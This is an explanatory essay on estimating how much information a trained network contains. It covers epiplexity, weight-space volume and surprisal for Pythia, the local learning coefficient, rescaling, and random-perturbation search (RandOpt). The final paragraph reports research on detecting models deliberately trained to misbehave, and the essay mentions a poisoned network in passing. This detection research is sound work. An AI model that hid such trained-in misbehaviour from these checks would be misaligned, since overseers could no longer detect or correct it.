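Under these definitions, a deterministic program can create information. A secure pseudorandom generator turns a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin flips. If it stretches 256 random bits to a million, the result has only 256 bits of Shannon entropy, but its time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits. Finzi and colleagues prove a general version of this, assuming that secure generators exist. But all the new information is apparent randomness, and the epiplexity stays close to constant.

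For structure, the evidence comes mainly from experiments. Finzi and colleagues used cellular automata, in which a row of cells changes step by step. Each cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps:

- Under rule 15, the models quickly learned to predict the result, so there was little entropy or epiplexity.
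- Under rule 30, they made no progress, which indicates high entropy and almost no epiplexity.
- Under rule 54, they kept improving slowly as they learned more of the patterns, so both quantities were substantial.

All three rules are equally short and take the same computation to run, but only rule 54 produced much learnable structure.

The amount of information depends on how much computing power the observer has. In another experiment with rule 54, epiplexity rose as the models got more computing power, then dropped abruptly, probably because the models could simulate the rule step by step and no longer needed a collection of shortcuts. AlphaZero's tens of millions of parameters are like those shortcuts, since an observer who could check every possible game would need only a short program.

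### Estimating epiplexity

Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. Their simpler method uses the formula that Blier and Ollivier suggested. The estimate is the area between the curve of the loss during training and the final loss.

Combined with the Chinchilla law, this method gives a formula for a data set of D tokens when computing power is practically unlimited:

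epiplexity = β/(1 − β) × D₀^β × D^(1−β)

For language, β is 0.285 and D₀ is 1.49 billion tokens, so the formula gives about 26 billion nats, or 38 billion bits, for 300 billion tokens. That is about 5% of the total information in the text, and the rest looks random even to such a powerful observer.

The result describes what a very large model could learn, since Pythia 31M can store less than a billion bits. For a small model trained on a lot of text, the area under the curve is at best an upper limit on what the model learned, because it can greatly exceed what the weights can hold. If Pythia 31M's loss had averaged only 0.01 nats per token above its final value, the area over 300 billion tokens would be 4.3 billion bits, more than four times what the model can store.

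Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that their simpler method isn't rigorous. Their more careful method trains a student network on text generated by a teacher network. The sender and receiver both have the current student at each step, so sending a sample from the teacher takes only about as many bits as the KL divergence between the two networks' predictions. The total is the length of an actual code for the student's weights. The simpler method's estimates were usually several times larger, though the two methods mostly ranked data sets in the same order.

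### Whether training creates information

Epiplexity partly supports the claim that training creates information, because it measures information relative to an observer's computing power. AlphaZero's training produced something new and useful for an observer who can use its weights but lacks the computing power to repeat the training. For an observer with unlimited computing power, the training only rearranged what was already in the rules of the game.

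But the theory is still far from explaining a network of AlphaZero's size. Finzi and colleagues prove that the epiplexity of some data sources grows at least logarithmically with the amount of data, which they call a very modest amount of epiplexity. They think there is probably no general limit on how far the epiplexity of a program's output can exceed the program's length, but they haven't proved it.

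Epiplexity also doesn't justify using log2(1/p) as the amount of information created. Epiplexity depends on the data and the time limit, while the surprisal depends on the starting distribution and the target region. For example, suppose a network memorises a million yes-or-no labels that a secure pseudorandom generator produced from a 256-bit seed. A random network is about as unlikely to fit these labels as a million coin flips are to match them, so the surprisal is around a million bits. The mutual information between the labels and the weights is at most 256 bits, because the seed determines all the labels. The labels' Kolmogorov complexity is little more than the length of the generator and the seed, and their epiplexity is close to zero.

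## How far the number depends on the starting distribution and the tolerance

A model's surprisal depends on the model and on the researcher's choices, including the starting distribution, the tolerance and the point where the search begins. Some of these choices change the surprisal by hundreds of millions of bits.

### A surprisal larger than the file

Pythia 31M's estimated surprisal is 39 bits per weight, which is more than the 32 bits per weight in the copy described earlier. EleutherAI's download stores each weight in only 16 bits. The file is 86.2 megabytes, but about 25 megabytes of that matches the size of six fixed tables, one per layer, with 2,048 × 2,048 yes-or-no entries each. The weights take up the other 61 megabytes, or 488 million bits, about 41% of the estimated total surprisal of 1.2 billion bits.

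EleutherAI says that until February 2026 the download address held a version trained on text with duplicates removed. Scherlis and Belrose published their estimate in 2025, so they probably measured that version. It has the same number of weights, so the comparison still holds.

If the starting distribution made every possible file of 16-bit weights equally likely, each file would have a probability of 1 in 2^488,000,000. The target region includes at least the trained model's own file, so the region's surprisal could not exceed 488 million bits. Under a bell curve, the surprisal could exceed that limit, because some files have much lower probabilities than they would if all files were equally likely.

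Nobody would initialise a network by picking a file uniformly at random, because many of the weights would be enormous. But a program could flip a coin, then draw the weights from the usual bell curve on heads and pick a uniformly random file on tails. Any region would then have at least half the probability that either method gives it, so its surprisal would be at most 1 bit above the lower of its surprisals under the two methods. Half of all draws would still be ordinary starting weights, but Pythia's surprisal would be at most 1 bit above 488 million bits.

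The excess over the file size could come from weights far from zero or from an underestimate of the volume. Scherlis and Belrose give a formula that separates the effects of distance and volume. If the starting distribution is a bell curve centred on zero, the description length of a region depends only on its ordinary volume and its average squared distance from zero, measured in standard deviations.

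*pythia-31m (fp32)* lists a standard deviation of 0.02 for the starting weights, which allows a rough estimate of how large the trained weights would have to be for distance from zero alone to explain 39 bits per weight. Suppose that a network counts as matching only if it rounds to exactly the same 16-bit file. For a weight of 0.02, the matching interval is about 0.000015 wide and has a probability of about 1 in 5,400, or 12 bits. The improbability reaches 39 bits only for a weight of about 0.13, which is 6.5 standard deviations from zero. The weights are public, so anyone can check whether they are typically this large. If they are much smaller, most of the excess comes from underestimating the volume.

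EleutherAI's post on inductive bias mentions centring the bell curve on the trained weights instead. This removes the penalty for distance from the centre, but the result is no longer the probability of drawing the model at initialisation.

### Loosening the tolerance

If the network's behaviour changes like a bowl around the anchor, the divergence grows with the square of the distance. A tolerance 100 times looser then makes every radius 10 times longer. In n dimensions, this gives

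volume ∝ tolerance^(n/2)

Scherlis and Belrose found roughly this relation for Pythia. With 30.5 million weights, loosening the tolerance tenfold lowers the base-10 exponent by about 15 million, or 1.7 bits per weight. The exponent is about 360 million at 0.01 nats, and would be about 345 million at 0.1 nats and 375 million at 0.001 nats, a change of only about 4% per factor of ten.

At very loose tolerances the estimates become implausible. The trend continues up to about 10 nats, where the exponent is still about 314 million, a surprisal of more than a billion bits. But a tolerance of 10 nats should exclude very few networks. Pythia's vocabulary has 50,304 tokens, and a network that gives them all the same probability diverges from any model by at most ln(50,304), or 10.8 nats. It diverges from a trained language model by several nats less, because the trained model is itself uncertain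 about the next token. A freshly initialised network gives the tokens nearly equal probabilities, so most random draws should fall within 10 nats, and the surprisal should be close to zero. Either the rule about straight lines excludes nearly all of these networks, or the sampled directions miss them.

Suppose that nearly every random network passes at a tolerance of 10 nats and that the volume follows the n/2 rule from there down to 0.01 nats. The surprisal at 0.01 nats would then be only about 150 million bits, or 5 bits per weight. This estimate is unreliable because the volume may grow much faster at loose tolerances, since a network already far from the anchor may hardly get worse as it moves farther away. But the calculation shows that the true figure could be far below 1.2 billion bits.

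Very tight tolerances can also cause numerical errors. At a tolerance of a millionth of a nat, the volume of the poisoned ConvNeXt network appeared to collapse. Scherlis and Belrose traced this to the limited precision of the computer's arithmetic, which prevented the search for the radius from converging.

### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory concentrates on how fast the volume shrinks as the tolerance tightens. Let V(c) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within c of the minimum. For very small c,

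V(c) ≈ constant × c^λ

apart from slowly varying factors. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient.

If the loss is x² + y², for example, the region is a disc with area πc, so λ is 1. If the loss is x² and y has no effect, the region is a strip of width 2√c, and λ is 1/2. If the loss is x⁴, the strip has width 2c^(1/4), and λ is 1/4. Making the tolerance 100 times tighter shrinks these regions by factors of 100, 10 and about 3. A lower coefficient means more of the weights, or combinations of them, can vary without raising the loss much, so researchers use the coefficient as a measure of a network's complexity.

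The coefficient equals n/2 when the loss curves upwards in every direction, and it is lower when some directions are flatter. Earlier studies of neural networks found values below n/2. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that their slope is still n/2 because KL divergence may have fewer flat directions than the training loss, and because the bell curve limits how much the flat directions can contribute. Their sampling method may also help explain the result. The steep axes mostly determine the radius in a random direction, so the radius grows with the square root of the tolerance even if most axes are flat. Raising that radius to the nth power gives a slope of n/2 whatever the true slope is.

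Researchers disagree about whether the constant in the formula matters. With N training examples, a Bayesian learner can roughly distinguish networks whose average losses differ by more than 1/N. Setting c to 1/N gives

surprisal ≈ λ log2(N) − log2(constant)

The constant may matter in practice, although some argue that it is unimportant because the first term always exceeds it with enough data. Since log2(N) grows very slowly, that may take more data than anyone has. Curvatures in real networks also vary over many orders of magnitude, so there is no clear line between flat directions and steep ones.

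Pythia's training text had about 300 billion tokens, and with N that large, changing λ by 1 changes (1/N)^λ by only 11.5 orders of magnitude. If two networks' constants differed by 10,000 orders of magnitude, like the volumes of the good and bad solutions that Huang and colleagues compared, the network with the larger constant would need a λ about 870 higher to offset the difference. So for realistic amounts of data, the constant can easily determine which region is larger.

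### One function with many volumes

The size of a region can also change while the network's behaviour stays the same. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed this by applying the ReLU rescaling to whole layers. Multiplying one layer's n1 weights by α and dividing the next layer's n2 weights by α multiplies the volume of a small box around the network by

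α^(n1 − n2)

Suppose a network has 1,000 weights in its first layer and 100 in its second. Doubling every weight in the first layer and halving every weight in the second makes the box 2^900 times larger. The box's surprisal under a uniform distribution therefore falls by 900 bits, even though the network computes exactly the same function.

Dinh and colleagues also proved that the low-loss region around every minimum of such a network has infinite volume, unless all the weights in one of the layers are zero. If the layers differ in size, rescaling can make a box of low-loss weights grow without limit. If they are equal in size, rescaling by ever larger factors produces infinitely many separate boxes of the same volume, all connected within the low-loss region. Ordinary volume therefore can't rank these solutions. Measures based on curvature fail too, because rescaling can make the curvature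 in the sharpest direction arbitrarily large.

Some later measures avoid this by taking the size of the weights into account. *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) defines a measure that rescaling whole layers or single units does not change. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) warns that other corrections work for one kind of rescaling but fail for another.

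Using the initialisation distribution partly solves the problem, because rescaled copies with huge weights then add almost nothing to the total. Changing the units of the weights also leaves the region's probability the same, as long as the starting distribution is converted to match. Dinh and colleagues similarly note that the KL divergence in Hinton and van Camp's bits-back argument, unlike flatness, doesn't change when the weights are described differently.

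However, the local volume still depends on which copy of the function is the anchor. Two rescaled copies can lie at different distances from zero and have neighbourhoods of different shapes, so they can have different surprisals despite identical behaviour. Only the total probability of all the networks that compute the function avoids this dependence. Pythia's GELU units don't allow the exact ReLU rescaling, but its attention layers allow a similar one. These layers compare tokens by multiplying two sets of numbers, and doubling the weights that produce one set while halving those that produce the other leaves the products unchanged.

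The surprisal also depends on the starting distribution, even when the target stays the same. Suppose a network works only if one weight is between 0.99 and 1.01. If the starting distribution is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, the surprisal is 7.7 bits. With a standard deviation of 10, it is 10.3 bits, and with a standard deviation of 0.1, it is about 76 bits.

### Guessing from a pretrained model

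Random search can also start from a model that someone has already trained. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) took pretrained language models, which had already learned from large amounts of text, and looked for better ones by adding noise to the weights:

w′ = w + σ × noise

The noise for each weight comes from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and σ is a few thousandths.

Gan and Isola first measured how common good models are near the original. They made 500 perturbed versions of each of several Qwen2.5 models and counted how many did at least as well as the original. On GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, the share rose from 0% for the model with 0.5 billion parameters to 64% for the one with 32 billion. On Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, it rose from 8% to 60%. They call the surroundings of the large models "thickets"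 because they are dense with improvements. Most improved models are specialists. For instance, noise that helps with mathematics may harm performance in chemistry.

They applied this in a method called RandOpt, which draws 5,000 perturbed models, tests each on 200 training problems, keeps the 50 best and combines their answers by vote. They compared it with three standard methods for further training a pretrained model, using the same amount of training computation. PPO and GRPO are reinforcement-learning methods that use gradients. Evolution strategies (ES) also perturb the weights at random, but combine the scores into an update and repeat the process many times. The table gives some of the accuracies in per cent, including those for ES with 50 votes per answer. MBPP is a set of short programming problems.

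| Model and task | Original | PPO | GRPO | ES | RandOpt, 50 votes | ES, 50 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, Countdown | 0.1 | 14.8 | 13.0 | 14.9 | 8.4 | 11.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, Countdown | 10.0 | 35.3 | 32.6 | 55.6 | 58.4 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, GSM8K | 79.8 | 83.1 | 83.2 | 85.8 | 87.1 | 87.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 79.8 | 81.6 | 80.2 | 82.4 | 86.7 | 87.5 |
| OLMo3 7B Instruct, Countdown | 64.8 | 69.0 | 68.5 | 71.0 | 85.0 | 75.6 |
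| OLMo3 7B base, MBPP | 29.1 | 57.9 | 58.5 | 61.8 | 40.5 | 56.8 |

RandOpt did best against the standard methods on mathematics with the larger models, but voting gives it an advantage over methods that answer once. Gan and Isola found that PPO, GRPO and ES also improved with voting, to about 79% on Countdown with OLMo3 7B Instruct. Some of RandOpt's gains are also superficial. On GSM8K with Qwen2.5 3B, 19.0 percentage points of its accuracy came from questions the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format, and another 12.3 points came from questions the original model had got wrong.

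Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026), in *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, tested how well RandOpt works without voting. With Qwen2.5 1.5B, the best of 1,000 perturbed models scored 66.1% on GSM8K, compared with 61.5% for the original model. On the harder problems in MATH-500, it scored 39.8%, slightly below the original's 41.0%. A search that used earlier scores to choose where to look next did about as well or better with 200 tries.

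Voting also requires running 50 models for every answer. In *Iterative RandOpt*, a follow-up post from MIT, Gan and Isola avoid this by training a single model on the best models' answers and then searching again around that model. After four rounds, OLMo3 7B Instruct reached 92.9% on GSM8K without voting. The method is no longer pure guessing, because training on the answers uses gradients.

### When guessing works

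RandOpt needs a pretrained model. When Gan and Isola applied it to untrained language models, accuracy stayed near zero at every size, as one would expect from guess-and-check on networks this large. It also failed with GPT-2, which is pretrained but has only 0.1 billion parameters.

A smaller experiment suggests why pretraining helps. Gan and Isola trained a network to continue curves, then drew 1,000 perturbed versions and looked for ones that could continue a straight line. Without pretraining, none came close. After pretraining on waves, lines and several other shapes, the perturbed networks continued the line in many different ways, some of them correct. After pretraining only on lines, the original network was already nearly perfect, so perturbing it didn't help. Varied pretraining thus seems to put useful abilities close to the original weights, where random perturbation can find them.

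Liu, in *When does RandOpt work?* (2026), compared guessing (RandOpt) with the gradient-based optimiser Adam on a similar task. Liu trained a small network to predict the next point of a sine wave, then adapted it to generate longer stretches, feeding each prediction back in as input. Adam was much better on the shortest stretch, with an error of 0.000011 against RandOpt's 0.00036. RandOpt did better on the two longer stretches, with an error of 0.081 against Adam's 0.234 at five times the length, and 0.364 against 0.395 at 20 times.

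Liu suggests that the loss is roughly a smooth bowl for short stretches, so gradients lead toward the minimum. For long stretches, the loss surface becomes rugged, and Adam tends to end up producing outputs near zero, which are never very wrong. Random jumps can escape such a trap. But the results varied with the random seed, and Liu did not tune the two methods systematically.

### A few bits from a better starting point

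If 64% of the perturbed models do at least as well as the original, drawing one of them has a surprisal of 0.64 bits. Someone who already has the pretrained model and the same random number generator needs about 12.3 bits to identify the best of 5,000 perturbed models, and about 400 bits to identify the best 50. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, using those 50 models raises accuracy on GSM8K from 58.8% to 76.4%.

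Gradient training can also produce changes with short descriptions. Cendra and colleagues cite TinyLoRA, a method that reached 91% on GSM8K by training 13 parameters added to a Qwen2.5 model. At 32 bits each, those parameters take up 416 bits.

Some of these bits do not reflect a real improvement. In one run by Cendra and colleagues, the best candidates' scores on the selection problems rose from about 80% to 88%, but their accuracy on new problems stayed near 68%. The bits used to choose among these candidates mostly reflected which ones had been lucky on the selection problems.

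The small numbers cover only the last step, so the surprisal of the pretrained model itself could still be huge. Someone without that model would need a description of it too. The target is also much looser than the one for Pythia, because many different models can score well on a benchmark. A random perturbation would probably almost never match one particular fine-tuned model to within 0.01 nats. The surprisal of further training therefore depends on whether the target is any model with the new skill or a near-copy of the one that training produced.

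### Which comparisons survive

Comparisons are safest between networks with the same architecture, starting distribution and tolerance. If both volumes follow the n/2 rule, changing the tolerance shifts both surprisals by the same amount. The sampling method could still bias the comparison. Scherlis and Belrose worry that a sophisticated preconditioner could favour one network over another, so they also show estimates made without it.

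Even these comparisons mix distance with volume. Pythia's surprisal rises during training, but part of the rise could come from the weights moving away from zero. Remeasuring each checkpoint with a bell curve centred on its own weights would show how much. Rescaling is probably a smaller problem, since ordinary training is unlikely to produce the extreme rescaled copies that Dinh and colleagues constructed.

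Comparisons between networks of different sizes are much less reliable. Suppose that at a tolerance of 0.01 nats, a network with 30 million weights has a probability of 1 in 10 to the power 360 million, and one with 60 million weights has a probability of 1 in 10 to the power 370 million. By the n/2 rule, loosening the tolerance to 0.1 nats changes the exponents to 345 million and 340 million, which makes the larger network more probable. Changing the starting distribution can also reverse the ranking. A surprisal can't be compared directly with the size of a file or the number of bits a model has memorised either, because the surprisal can change by hundreds of millions of bits while the model stays the same.

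Even a fair comparison may not be useful. EleutherAI later tested whether local volume could pick out models deliberately trained to misbehave. It expected noise in the weights to change these models' behaviour more than that of normal models, but on average the noise changed it slightly less, and the measure separated the two groups poorly. In another test, EleutherAI used small local volumes to flag unusual inputs. The average score was 0.38, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the best method based on the models' internal activity scored 0.76. After these results, EleutherAI said it had no current plans to continue the research.
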